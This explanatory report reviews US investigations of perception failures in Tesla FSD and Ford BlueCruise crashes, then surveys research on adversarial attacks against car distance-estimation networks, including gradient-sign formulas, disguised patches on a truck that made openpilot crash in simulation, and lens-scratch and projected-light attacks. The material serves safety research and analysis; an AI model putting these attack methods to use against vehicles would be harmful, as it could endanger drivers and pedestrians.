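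Rare scenes are hard to cover with driving data, even from a large fleet. Openpilot's users have driven roughly 100 million miles, so a scene that occurs once in ten million miles would have appeared about ten times. Ten examples cover few of the ways a lorry, for example, can lie across a road. Combinations of rare features are even rarer. If two independent features each appear in one image in a thousand, they appear together in one in a million. A larger fleet finds more of these rare scenes, but it also encounters more new ones.

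A fleet also collects images more easily than true distances, and the instruments that measure those distances work poorly in some of the same conditions as the camera. Guo and colleagues note that wet asphalt reflects lidar pulses away from the sensor, and that reflective, transparent and very dark surfaces return few of them. Pixels without a lidar return are excluded from both training and testing. The error measured in rain therefore omits some of the surfaces where the network had the fewest distances to learn from, and more driving with the same sensors would not supply the missing distances.

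## Have perception failures of this kind caused crashes on public roads?

US investigators have documented crashes in which a driver-assistance system lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. It is harder to show that this failure caused the crash, because a single collision can involve a perception error, a design choice and an inattentive driver. Manufacturers program some ACC systems to ignore stationary objects at high speed, and the driver of a Level 2 car has to brake whenever the system doesn't.

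Most of the evidence comes from two agencies. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety. It starts with a preliminary evaluation of a suspected defect, which it must upgrade to an engineering analysis before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates individual accidents, determines their probable causes and makes recommendations.

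### Tesla's cameras in poor visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is, despite its name, a Level 2 system. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes it as relying exclusively on cameras. Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. It also introduced software to detect when conditions such as glare degrade the cameras' view and to warn the driver.

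The agency opened its inquiry in October 2024 after four reported crashes and had identified nine by March 2026. One person died and one was injured. The person who died was a pedestrian hit by a 2021 Model Y, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. The fatal crash was therefore not a collision with a lead vehicle.

In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or it gave no alert until immediately before the collision. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed additional crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a lead vehicle in its path or had never detected it. These crashes are the closest match in the official record to the failures researchers measure in fog and darkness. However, the agency's summary does not say how many of them there were, what distances FSD estimated or what the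 drivers did.

Tesla began work on an update to the warning software on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. Tesla said in April 2025 that a new way of processing the camera signal, which it calls "direct photon counting", eliminates the degradation caused by glare. NHTSA had no information on when Tesla released this change or which cars had it.

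In March 2026 the agency upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis (NHTSA, 2026), which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and concerns the failure to detect degraded visibility and warn the driver. The upgrade means the agency considers the evidence worrying enough to investigate further, but it is not a finding that FSD is defective.

### Ford BlueCruise and stationary cars at night

Two crashes in 2024 are documented in much more detail. In these, Ford Mustang Mach-Es hit stationary vehicles, and three people were killed in total. Both drivers were using BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that lets the driver take their hands off the wheel on certain motorways. According to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), each car had a forward-facing camera, one mid-range radar and four short-range radars, so the system was not camera-only.

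The first crash happened in San Antonio, Texas, at 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024. The Ford was travelling at 120 km/h when it hit a Honda CR-V stopped in the centre lane. The weather was clear, street lamps lit the road, and the line of sight to the Honda was unobstructed for about 400 m, or 12 seconds at that speed. Neither the driver nor the car braked or steered away.

In the last five seconds before the crash, the driver looked at the road for about one second in total. He spent most of the remaining time looking at the central screen, where he was following directions to a charging station. The car had warned him twice in the previous half-minute to look at the road. The module that should have stored what the car's sensors detected recorded nothing about the crash, so their detections are unknown. Ford suggested that a sudden loss of power might have prevented the recording. Data from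 another module showed that AEB was switched on but never requested braking, which the NTSB attributes to the system not detecting a hazard.

The second crash happened in Philadelphia at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March 2024. A Ford travelling at 117 km/h hit a stationary Hyundai Elantra and pushed it into a Toyota Prius stopped in front of it. This time the module worked and stored the combined camera and radar reading for the lead vehicle every 0.2 seconds. The Elantra's distance can be estimated from the Ford's speed and the time left before impact.

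| Time before impact | Approximate distance to the Elantra | Recorded lead vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 s | 64 m | moving vehicle at 71 m, 4.7 m to the right |
| 1.8 s | 57 m | moving vehicle at 71 m, 5.1 m to the right |
| 1.6 to 0.6 s | 51 to 19 m | none |
| 0.4 s | 13 m | stationary vehicle at 15 m |
| 0.2 s | 6 m | stationary vehicle at 8 m |

The moving vehicle was probably a Hyundai Genesis that had just swerved around the stopped cars. For at least the next second, the system reported no lead vehicle, although the Elantra was directly ahead. When the Elantra appeared in the data, the recorded distance was only about 2 m too long, which the timing of the samples could explain. The system therefore failed to detect the Elantra earlier, rather than failing to measure its distance. This left almost no time to react, since full braking for 0.4 seconds would have cut the Ford's speed of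 32 m/s by only about 4 m/s.

An image stored one second before impact shows the Elantra about 30 m away, with what looks like a person beside it, but the camera system never detected a threat. The NTSB thinks the late detection most likely came from the radar. The system gave that detection a confidence of 0 on a scale of 0 to 5, and AEB brakes only at 5. A forward-collision warning was requested only in the last 0.2 seconds, and nobody knows whether the driver received it.

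She was facing forward but probably looking at a phone she was holding above the steering wheel. The NTSB estimates that her blood alcohol was 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, roughly twice the 0.08 g/dL at which Pennsylvania presumes a driver to be impaired. She was also driving well above the work zone's limit of 72 km/h. The road's geometry allowed a clear view of about 160 m, a distance that takes 5 seconds to cover at her speed and 8 seconds at the limit. The Genesis may have blocked part of that view, but the module's two seconds of data do not show when it changed lanes.

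### An error or a design choice?

Better perception would not have made the ACC brake in either crash. Ford programmed it not to slow down for stationary vehicles when the car is travelling above a certain speed, which the NTSB gives as 65 mph (105 km/h) and NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025) gives as 62 mph (100 km/h). Both Fords were going faster than that. A vehicle counts as stationary only if the sensors have never registered it as moving, so the rule does not cover a lead vehicle that slows to a stop while the system is tracking it.

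Ford's reason was the risk of false alarms. At long range its sensors may mistake a sign, an overpass or a bridge abutment for a stopped car, and unnecessary sudden braking endangers the traffic behind. The owner's manual warned that ACC is not a collision-avoidance system, but it did not specifically mention this limit.

The lack of ACC braking is therefore not evidence of a perception failure. The evidence comes from the Philadelphia recording and from AEB, which Ford does not switch off for stationary vehicles when the car is travelling at high speed. Even with AEB, it is hard to tell a perception failure from a design choice, because Ford chose how much confidence to require before the car brakes. The company told the NTSB that it would not expect current AEB systems using cameras and radar to reach that confidence in conditions like these.

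The NTSB named the driver's failure to respond as the probable cause of both crashes. It listed the inability of the car's systems to detect and respond to the Honda as a contributing factor in the San Antonio crash. For the Philadelphia crash, it listed the driver's speed and Ford's failure to integrate its speed-limiting function properly with BlueCruise as contributing factors. It did not list missed detection as a cause of the Philadelphia crash, although that is the one where the recording shows it.

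NHTSA opened its own inquiry in April 2024 and upgraded it in January 2025 to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 129,222 Mach-Es. By then it had found 32 crashes and 2,004 reports without a crash among Ford vehicles with BlueCruise or a related hands-on system. Besides the two fatal crashes, four were frontal collisions with a stopped or slow-moving vehicle or another stationary object in the lane. In many of the reports without a crash, ACC had not slowed for a vehicle ahead, and the owner had to brake hard or the collision-avoidance system activated.

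Some of those vehicles were moving slowly. If the sensors had registered their movement, Ford's rule about stationary objects should not have applied, so these reports may include perception errors. NHTSA did not sort the reports by cause, but it concluded that limits in detecting stationary vehicles at highway speed and at night "appear to be factors" in the collisions. The inquiry was still open in June 2025, when the agency asked Ford for more data in *Information Request ID EA25001-01* (2025).

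### Braking when nothing is there

Drivers have reported the kind of false alarm that worried Ford. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an inquiry (*Unexpected Brake Activation*, 2022) into 354 complaints that Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from 2021 and 2022 had braked suddenly for no apparent reason. The agency's closing document puts the number at 314. Drivers call this phantom braking. It happened while they were using ACC, either alone or as part of Autopilot or FSD, and the agency treats it as separate from AEB.

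NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) reports about 25,900 incidents in a population of 695,000 cars by the time the agency closed the inquiry on 29 June 2026. The cars typically lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds. Losing 15 mph in two seconds means decelerating at about 3.4 m/s², which is close to the limits of 3 to 3.5 m/s² that engineers give for ACC braking. Many of these events may therefore have been ordinary ACC braking in response to a false reading.

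Drivers saw no vehicle ahead that could have triggered the braking, and many described sunny roads with shadows across them. One would expect this from a network that treats dark edges as obstacles, as MonoDepth did in van Dijk and de Croon's experiments. However, those experiments did not involve Tesla's software, and NHTSA did not identify a cause. NHTSA did find that some of Tesla's complaint and field data were consistent with the timing of the switch to cameras alone. This suggests a link, but complaints also rose around a recall, the opening of the inquiry and related news coverage.

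NHTSA identified no collisions. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars did not stop completely or leave their lanes. Tesla released software updates aimed at the problem in early 2022, and reports later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. The agency closed the inquiry without requiring action from Tesla because the demonstrated hazard was low, but said this was not a finding that no defect exists.

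In these incidents, missing a real vehicle was far more dangerous than braking for an imaginary one. But the Teslas slowed only briefly, and their drivers overrode the braking. A car that made an emergency stop for every doubtful object could cause many rear-end collisions, so Ford should not necessarily have made its cars more willing to brake.

### What track tests had covered

A track test avoids some of these uncertainties because the testers know where the target is and can repeat the same approach. When Ford built the two Mach-Es, however, the main test programmes used much lower speeds. The NTSB compared their tests with a stopped car ahead:

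| Programme | Highest test speed |
|---|---|
| US government's New Car Assessment Program | 40 km/h for AEB, 72 km/h for collision warning |
| Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) | 40 km/h for AEB |
| Euro NCAP | 80 km/h |

The Mach-E did well in all three programmes, but a good result at 40 km/h is weak evidence that a system can stop for a stationary car from 120 km/h. Braking from 120 km/h takes about nine times the distance, so the system has to detect the stopped car from much further away. If ACC brakes at no more than 3.5 m/s², stopping from that speed takes about 160 m. In the image from the camera described in the first section, a car at that distance meets the road fewer than six pixels below the horizon.

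IIHS raised its top test speed to 69 km/h in April 2025. Euro NCAP's tests of assisted driving now include a "cut-out", in which the car ahead changes lanes and reveals another vehicle two or three seconds away. This resembles what may have happened in Philadelphia, but the car being tested travels at no more than 90 km/h and the revealed vehicle is moving. Euro NCAP has not run these tests on any Mach-E.

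The NTSB concluded from the track results that if the Philadelphia driver had kept to the speed limit, the systems would have been more likely to warn her sooner or reduce the severity of the crash. That inference about speed is reasonable, but the results are less useful for the Tesla inquiry because the standard scenarios vary the lead vehicle's speed and movement rather than the amount of fog or glare.

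### Why crash reports don't give a failure rate

Since July 2021, a standing order from NHTSA has required manufacturers to report a crash if a Level 2 system was in use within 30 seconds of it and the crash involved a death, a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user, a trip to hospital, a deployed airbag or a vehicle that was towed away. By December 2025, Tesla had reported 2,439 crashes, about 85% of the total, according to the NTSB. Ford had reported 35, and nine manufacturers had each reported fewer than 10.

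Reported crashes per vehicle are almost meaningless as a way to compare the safety of Ford's and Tesla's systems. Ford told NHTSA that about 2.54 million of its vehicles have a Level 2 system, which gives 14 reported crashes per million vehicles. Dividing Tesla's reports by the 3.2 million vehicles in the FSD inquiry gives about 760 per million, 55 times as many. But the vehicle counts come from different inquiries, and neither accounts for miles driven with the system on. A system that people use every day will accumulate more crashes than one they rarely use, even if both are equally safe per mile.

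The companies also differ in how they learn about crashes. Tesla's cars send data to the company, and this data was the source for 83% of its reports. Ford's data programmes did not transmit whether an airbag had deployed. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the NTSB. The NTSB concluded that the federal database probably misses some crashes and does not fully reflect their causes.

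Tesla's own figures may also be incomplete. The company told NHTSA that data and labelling problems had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period. Tesla reported the fatal crash of 28 November 2023 only on 27 June 2024. In November 2026, Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, described three further fatal crashes in which Autopilot or FSD was reportedly engaged, and questioned how much the public can learn from partly redacted federal records.

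Even a complete list of crashes would not give a failure rate for distance estimation. A report that BlueCruise was active covers both ACC and lane centring, and AEB may have been on or off. The 30-second rule also includes crashes that happened after the driver switched the system off. To find out whether perception failed, investigators need the sensor data, which no federal rule requires cars to record. The list also omits every failure that a driver corrected in time. Ford's 2,004 reports without a crash give some idea of how common these failures may be, but they depend on which owners complained.

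A 2024 IIHS study of BMW and Nissan models, cited by the NTSB, avoids some of these problems by comparing similar cars with and without a Level 2 system. It found no lower crash rate for the cars with Level 2. The result reflects the whole system and how drivers behave when they use it, so it cannot show how often the distance estimate was wrong.

### Deliberate attacks

None of these investigations attributes a crash to a deliberate attack on a car's perception, such as an altered camera image or an adversarial patch on a vehicle or the road. The defects NHTSA describes involve poor visibility, stationary vehicles and unexplained braking, and the causes the NTSB names include distraction, alcohol, speed and the limits of Ford's system.

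This is only weak evidence that such attacks don't happen, because the investigators were looking for other causes and the surviving data would rarely reveal an attack. In Philadelphia, the Ford stored one forward image per second at 120 by 160 pixels, and the NTSB could not tell from them whether the Elantra's rear lights were on. A printed patch could easily be unrecognisable at that resolution, and a change too faint for a person to notice in the original image would almost certainly be lost.

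## How can small pixel changes alter the estimated distance?

A distance network computes its estimate from all the pixel values in the image, so a slight change to any of them can shift the estimate a little. The effects of random changes, such as ordinary camera noise, mostly cancel out. An attacker chooses changes that all shift the estimate in the same direction. Together they can add several metres, even if no pixel looks different.

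### Following the gradient

To choose these changes, an attacker needs to know how the estimated distance responds to each pixel value. The gradient is a list of these responses, with one number per pixel value. A positive number means that raising the pixel value slightly would increase the estimated distance, and a negative number means that raising it slightly would reduce the estimated distance. Engineers also use gradients to adjust the network's settings during training, but the attacker keeps those settings fixed and adjusts the image.

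Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method, which requires only one gradient calculation:

x' = x + ε · sign(∇J)

Here x is the original image, x' is the altered image, and J is the loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. ∇J is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. The sign function reduces each number in the gradient to +1 or −1, so every pixel value moves up or down by exactly ε, the largest change the attacker allows to any value. In an image with brightness levels from 0 to 255, ε = 2 changes each value by at most 2 levels, which people would be unlikely to notice.

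Goodfellow and colleagues worked with classifiers, which output a label. In one example, a change about the size of the smallest brightness step in an 8-bit image altered the label that the image classifier GoogLeNet gave a photograph. Distance estimation is regression, which outputs a number. *An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models* (2020) tested five attack methods on driving networks that perform regression and found that these networks, like classifiers, are highly vulnerable.

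An attack on a classifier succeeds when the label changes, but a regression model outputs a continuous value, so it has no label to change. Researchers normally choose a threshold and count any larger shift as a success, according to *UniAda* (2026), which attacks networks that output steering angles and acceleration. Success rates based on different thresholds are therefore not comparable. The choice of threshold matters in ACC because an error of 2 m is minor when the lead vehicle is 90 m away, but serious when the car is stopping 4 m behind it.

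In regression, a common choice for the loss J is the squared error, (D(x) − d)², where D(x) is the estimated distance and d the true one. Its gradient is 2(D(x) − d) times the gradient of D(x), so the attack pushes the estimate further in the direction it is already wrong. If the estimate is exactly right, the gradient is zero and the formula changes nothing. An attacker who wants the car to follow too closely can instead use D(x) itself as J, so that the change always lengthens the estimate. Subtracting the change instead of adding it shortens the estimate and causes needless braking.

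The iterated form of the method takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + α · sign(∇J(xₖ)))

The step size α is smaller than ε. After each step, if a value has moved more than ε from the original, the clip function puts it back at the limit. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) describes a version called projected gradient descent (PGD) as the de facto standard among gradient-based attacks. *White-Box Target Attack for EEG-Based BCI Regression Problems* (2019), from research on brain recordings, adapts the iterated method to regression with a preset target for how far the output should rise. Once the output has risen that far, the loss is zero and the image stops changing.

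### Adding up 150,528 tiny changes

A toy example shows how changes too small to notice can add up to metres. Suppose the distance estimate is simply a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant:

D(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the size Li and colleagues used, has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Suppose each weight is either +0.02 or −0.02 mm per brightness level. Changing one value by 2 levels then shifts the estimate by only 0.04 mm. If the attacker raises every value with a positive weight by 2 levels and lowers all the others by 2 levels, the estimate increases by 150,528 × 0.04 mm, or about 6 m. The estimated distance to a lead vehicle 45 m away becomes 51 m.

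Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If a coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down by 2 levels, about half the changes lengthen the estimate and half shorten it, so they mostly cancel. The typical shift is 0.04 mm times the square root of 150,528, or about 1.6 cm. Even the most effective of a thousand random patterns would add only about 5 cm. The chosen pattern shifts the estimate 388 times as far as typical noise, although each pixel changes by the same amount in both.

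By the same arithmetic, an attacker who can alter only part of the scene needs much stronger changes. If the lead vehicle fills 2% of the image and the attacker can alter only those pixels, a change of 2 levels shifts the estimate by 12 cm. A 6 m shift takes a change of 100 levels in each value, which is plainly visible. In a real network, the pixels on the vehicle probably affect the estimate more than those in the sky, so a smaller change might be enough, though the published patches are still visible patterns.

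Goodfellow and colleagues attributed networks' vulnerability mainly to this build-up of small changes. They tested a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when they changed every pixel by a quarter of the brightness range, although people could still read the digits.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes part of this explanation. It found that a network's response was less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction, so the network does not behave like one weighted sum all the way from the original image to the altered one. The toy example still works well for very small steps, over which a network's response is usually close to linear. The finding also helps explain why attackers recalculate the gradient after every step.

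### What the attacker has to control

An attacker with access to the digital image stream can change every pixel before the image reaches the network. The changes can be faint, and the attacker can recalculate them for each image or use a universal perturbation, a single pattern that works on many images. *UniAda* looks for one such pattern for a whole driving record. But the attacker first has to get into the car's electronics or software, and anyone who can do that may have simpler ways to cause a crash. Zhou and colleagues assume this kind of access in the attack described in the next section, and a later section covers a 2025 study of attacks on openpilot's distance output.

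A physical attack changes something in front of the camera's sensor, such as the back of the lead vehicle, the light falling on an object or the camera's cover. The attacker doesn't need access to the car's computer, but has much less control over the image. A printed pattern has to keep working despite printing errors, changing light and the camera's processing, and its size in the image changes as the cars move.

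Attacks also differ in how much the attacker has to know. A white-box attack uses the network's internal settings to calculate gradients, while a black-box attack uses only the network's outputs. Attackers can also design a pattern on a substitute network. Goodfellow and colleagues note that an image that fools one network often fools others with a different design or different training data.

| What the attacker alters | Knowledge used in published attacks | Visibility | Effect of distance and angle |
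|---|---|---|---|
| Digital image stream | usually the network's internals | can be too faint to notice | small, because the attacker can adapt the change to each image |
| Flat patch on the lead vehicle | the network's internals | visible, but can resemble an advertisement or dirt | usually weaker from far away or from the side |
| Pattern over the whole vehicle | the network's internals | visible | works from all sides, somewhat weaker from far away |
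| Light projected onto an object | only the network's outputs | visible | tested only in small indoor scenes |
| Scratch on the camera's cover | camera details and a similar network's outputs | hard to notice without close inspection | needs a bright light in a suitable part of the image |

### A patched truck in front of openpilot

*An Adversarial Attack on DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (Guo, Dipalma et al., 2021) tested how a physical patch would affect a complete ACC system. Earlier physical attacks had mostly used still images. In a closed loop, a patch that makes the ego vehicle speed up looks larger in the next frame, and it has to keep working as the gap closes.

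They imagined an attacker who puts the patch on the back of a truck, disguised as an advertisement, perhaps to commit insurance fraud or damage a rival company's reputation. This attacker has the same ACC system as the victim and knows exactly how it works. The researchers chose the back of the truck partly because many ACC systems crop the image before the network processes it, so a pattern on a nearby building would have no effect. They also thought advertising on a truck was more likely to be legal than altering a number plate or the road.

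The tests used openpilot 0.8.3, whose network estimates the lead vehicle's distance and speed and outputs a confidence between 0 and 1 that there is a lead vehicle. Below a confidence of 0.5, the software ignores the vehicle and accelerates towards the set speed. Above 0.5, it accelerates only if the estimated distance is at least about a third longer than the safe distance. At a steady 40 mph (64 km/h), openpilot's formula gives a safe distance of about 36 m, so the estimate would have to exceed about 48 m.

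Guo and colleagues designed the patch to both lower the confidence and increase the estimated distance. They collected images from the CARLA simulator in varied weather and at different gaps, then optimised one pattern to work across all of them, a technique called expectation over transformation. The patch should work at gaps below 20 m according to the paper, but below 25 m according to the poster of the same title by Guo, DiPalma and colleagues.

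In the run they describe in detail, the openpilot car followed a truck at about 40 mph with its set speed at 45 mph. The truck began slowing to a stop after 5 seconds. Without the patch, openpilot stopped about 4 m behind it. With the patch, the two vehicles behaved as follows:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 s | the truck starts to slow down, and the openpilot car later slows behind it |
| 17 s | the patch takes effect at a gap of 22.5 m |
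| 19.5 s | the openpilot car starts to accelerate |
| 22.5 to 24.5 s | the network detects the truck again at times, but with a distance that is much too long, so the car slows only slightly |
| 26.6 s | the openpilot car hits the truck |

The collision therefore came from a missed detection and a wrong distance together. Guo and colleagues say they could not rely on the wrong distance alone, because openpilot limits its acceleration whenever it detects a lead vehicle. But the wrong distance mattered when the detection briefly returned, because a correct reading would have required much harder braking.

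Guo and colleagues describe their results as early and give no success rate over repeated runs. They tested the patch only in CARLA, the simulator that also supplied the images used to design it. Their description of openpilot includes radar, but comma.ai's standard link between openpilot and CARLA has none, and they do not mention adding it. In the abstract of the proceedings version published two years later, *Adversarial Attacks on Adaptive Cruise Control Systems*, Guo, Sato and colleagues (2023) again report unsafe acceleration and a rear-end collision.

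Chen and colleagues caution that only some patches both mislead the network and cause unsafe driving. In their own tests, they changed the network's output directly instead of using a patch, with error sizes taken from earlier patch studies. Their crash results therefore show what happens after a patch has misled the network, but not how likely a patch is to do so.

### From printed patches to patterned cars

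Research on patches against monocular depth estimation, which uses a single camera, began slightly earlier. *Adversarial Patch Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation Networks* (2020) claims to present the first such attack in real scenes, using printed patterns. The attack aimed to change the estimated depth only around the patch. The paper suggests that monocular depth networks are inherently vulnerable because they rely too much on cues unrelated to depth.

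Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation with Optimal Adversarial Patches*, aimed to change the estimated distance of the whole vehicle. They limited the patch to a ninth of the vehicle's rear, used software to find the most effective position, and styled the pattern to look like rust or dirt. On 100 KITTI road scenes with the vehicle inserted 7 m away, the mean shift was 16.8 m for the network Monodepth2, 15.2 m for DepthHints and 6.3 m for Manydepth. These shifts are relative to each network's own estimate for the unpatched vehicle rather than the true distance.

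They then drove behind a real car on three routes. The mean depth error was 7.77 m over 1,278 video frames with the patch and 0.64 m over 1,291 frames without it. A separate detector that searched the depth maps for vehicles found the car in 5.2% of the frames with the patch and 90.7% of those without it. This is stronger evidence than a single photograph, because the patch kept working for more than four minutes of driving, through turns and changing shadows. However, the test used research networks rather than a production ACC system, and no controller acted on their output.

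In tests with a vehicle inserted at 7 to 35 m, the error was always above 3 m and was largest at close range. Such errors would interfere less with ACC starting to brake at a distance than with its braking later, when there is little time left.

In tests by Cheng and colleagues on Monodepth2, a patch covering 11% of the vehicle's rear shifted the depth estimate by at least 10 m for 65% of the vehicle's pixels. This suggests that their patches affect more than a small region, contrary to an objection in *APARATE* (2023), which presents a rival patch. *Physical 3D Adversarial Attacks against Monocular Depth Estimation* (2024) instead criticizes flat patches for failing from many viewpoints. It covers the whole vehicle with a pattern, and reports errors of more than 10 m with printed patterns on model vehicles.

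### Recent tests with real cameras

Stereo cameras are harder to fool because the pattern has to work in two views at once. Zhao, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale*, designed a whole-vehicle pattern that gives the car the same estimated depth as its background. They printed a sedan at 1:30 scale, applied the pattern and took 300 pairs of pictures with two phones. The pattern reduced the share of the car's pixels with a depth clearly different from the surroundings to 7 to 10%, from 40 to 56% with a plain finish. The effect was slightly weaker at 24 m than at 12 m (presumably the equivalent distances for a full-size car).

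As expected from the toy example, a random pattern did not hide the vehicle in simulation. For one stereo network, the share of clearly distinct pixels was 63% with a plain finish, 68% with random noise and 6% with the designed pattern. Zhao and colleagues also ran the Apollo driving software in simulation. It hit the vehicle with the designed pattern in 62 to 76% of runs, depending on the stereo network, and never hit the plain or randomly patterned one. These collision rates come from the simulator, and the tests with the printed car do not confirm them.

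In *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation*, Kusakabe, Hirose and colleagues (2025) projected patterns of light, which leave no mark on the object, onto furniture in a 1/12-scale indoor scene. A pattern designed in simulation made half of a locker vanish from the simulated depth map, but had much less effect when they projected it onto the physical scale model.

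Kusakabe and colleagues solved this by projecting each candidate pattern, photographing the result and keeping the patterns that worked best. Against Depth Anything V2, a much newer network, this cut the estimated depth difference between the locker and the background to 31% of its normal value. The search allowed for up to about 54,000 trial projections onto a stationary scene, which an attacker could hardly arrange in traffic. They also acknowledge that the light is strong enough for people to notice.

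In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*, He, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) describe an attack on the camera itself. Someone with brief access to a parked car scratches the lens or its cover, and bright lights then produce streaks in the image. When they simulated these streaks on real driving images from the nuScenes dataset, target vehicles appeared up to 32% closer or 36% farther away. The largest increase would make a vehicle 45 m away appear to be 61 m away. They also report substantial errors in tests with real scratched acrylic and glass covers, using a white SUV near a car park as the target.

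Those outdoor tests had no lidar to measure the true distance, so He and colleagues used estimates from a second camera with a clean cover, mounted next to the scratched one, as the reference. It is also uncertain how well the attack would work on ACC, because headlights were the most reliable trigger at night, but an ACC camera sees the tail lights of the car ahead. Sunlight reflecting off the car could also cause streaks, but He and colleagues found it a weaker and less consistent trigger.

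Attackers can also change the pattern while driving. In *Beyond Crash*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) used a display on the back of a lead vehicle to divert self-driving agents from their routes, and succeeded on 34 of 39 routes in the CARLA simulator. Their attack targets steering rather than distance, and their physical tests used a small model car indoors.

### Are physical attacks too conspicuous and fragile to matter?

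Researchers questioned early on whether small pixel changes would matter on the road. *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) changed pixel values by up to 51 of 255 levels and argued that the effect still would not persist across different distances and angles. A car takes many pictures of an object as it approaches, so a pattern that causes errors in only a few of them should do little harm.

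Later attackers, including Guo and colleagues, responded by optimising for many views at once. When Cheng and colleagues did this, their patches caused about 41% more error than patches designed without it. In their road tests, the detector missed the car in almost every frame, which is the best evidence against the 2017 argument. Zhao and colleagues likewise found that their pattern worked from every angle they simulated. These results show that the effects can survive a change of view.

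Attackers can make a physical patch look harmless, although they can't make it invisible. A driver may see a dirty panel or a strange advertisement without suspecting that it affects the car's distance estimate. Scratches are even easier to mistake for wear. However, disguising the patch restricts which patterns the attacker can use.

The objection still applies to ACC. Cheng and colleagues used a real car on real roads but tested research networks, while Guo and colleagues tested real ACC software but only in a simulator. None of these studies put a patch on a full-size vehicle and measured whether a car running a production ACC system drove into that vehicle.

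A patch may also stop working when the manufacturer updates the network. Zhao and colleagues' pattern for one stereo network worked almost as well on a similar one, leaving 9% of the vehicle's pixels distinct, but left 13% distinct on a network with a different design. The effect was still strong there, but all these networks do the same task with the same kind of input. Openpilot has changed since version 0.8.3 by far more than these networks differ from each other, so Guo and colleagues' result does not show whether their patch would work on it now.

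## When does a wrong distance lead to a collision?

A 15 m error in the estimated distance can cause a crash, cause an unnecessary slowdown or have no effect that anyone in the car would notice. The outcome depends on whether the estimate is too high or too low, when the error starts, how long it lasts and how fast the gap is closing.

An error has to pass through the rest of the ACC system before it affects anything on the road. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, write the whole cycle as one equation:

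xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, g(h(xₜ, e)))

Here xₜ is the true state of the traffic at time t, including the distance headway, and e stands for conditions such as rain or darkness. The functions h and g are the perception module and the controller, and f gives the next state. A perception error matters only if it changes the command. If the nearest vehicle is 150 m away and the car is already at its set speed, an estimate of 165 m leads to the same command as the correct distance. Once an error changes the command, its effects accumulate, because a car that wrongly accelerates has less room left when the next image arrives.

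Perception errors can make an ACC system unsafe even without an attacker. Miao and colleagues simulated a system whose perception errors grew in rain and fog, and collected 45 scenarios in which it became unsafe. They chose these scenarios to test a remedy, so the number doesn't measure how often such failures happen. Their system also steers, so some of the violations may have been lane departures rather than collisions.

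Large perception errors can also be harmless. *Sensor Data Validation and Driving Safety in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2022) argues that an attack can degrade a network's accuracy without creating a hazard, because safety depends on many other factors. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) tested representative earlier attacks on object detection in a closed loop, and none caused a collision or a traffic violation. Redesigning the attacks to account for the vehicle's motion made them much more effective.

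### Fifteen metres too long

Suppose the ego vehicle is doing 60 mph (26.8 m/s) and approaching a lead vehicle travelling at 35 mph (15.6 m/s). The closing speed v is 11.2 m/s. If the ego vehicle brakes at a steady rate a, the gap shrinks by v²/(2a) before the two speeds match. At openpilot's braking limit of 3.5 m/s², the latest an ACC system can start braking is therefore at a gap of about 18 m.

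Now suppose the estimated distance is 15 m too long but the speed estimate is correct. Braking starts when the estimate reaches 18 m, when the true gap is about 3 m. Avoiding a collision would require a deceleration of about 22 m/s², but tyres on a dry road can deliver only roughly 9.8 m/s², the value that Zhou and colleagues use for full braking. If the ACC system keeps to its own braking limit, the ego vehicle loses only 1 m/s of its closing speed and hits the lead vehicle at a relative speed of about 10 m/s (37 km/h).

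Other errors have very different effects in the same situation:

| Error | True gap when braking starts | Braking needed from there |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8 m | 3.5 m/s² |
| Distance 15 m too short | 32.8 m | 1.9 m/s² |
| Distance 15 m too long for 0.2 s, just as braking is due | 15.6 m | 4.0 m/s² |
| Closing speed 20% too low, distance correct | 11.4 m | 5.5 m/s² |
| Distance 15 m too long throughout | 2.8 m | 22 m/s² |

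An estimate that is too short makes the car brake early and gently, so any danger comes from the vehicle behind. An overestimate lasting 0.2 seconds has little effect, because the gap shrinks by only 2.2 m in that time. If it ends while the gap is still 40 m, it has no effect, because braking is not due for another two seconds.

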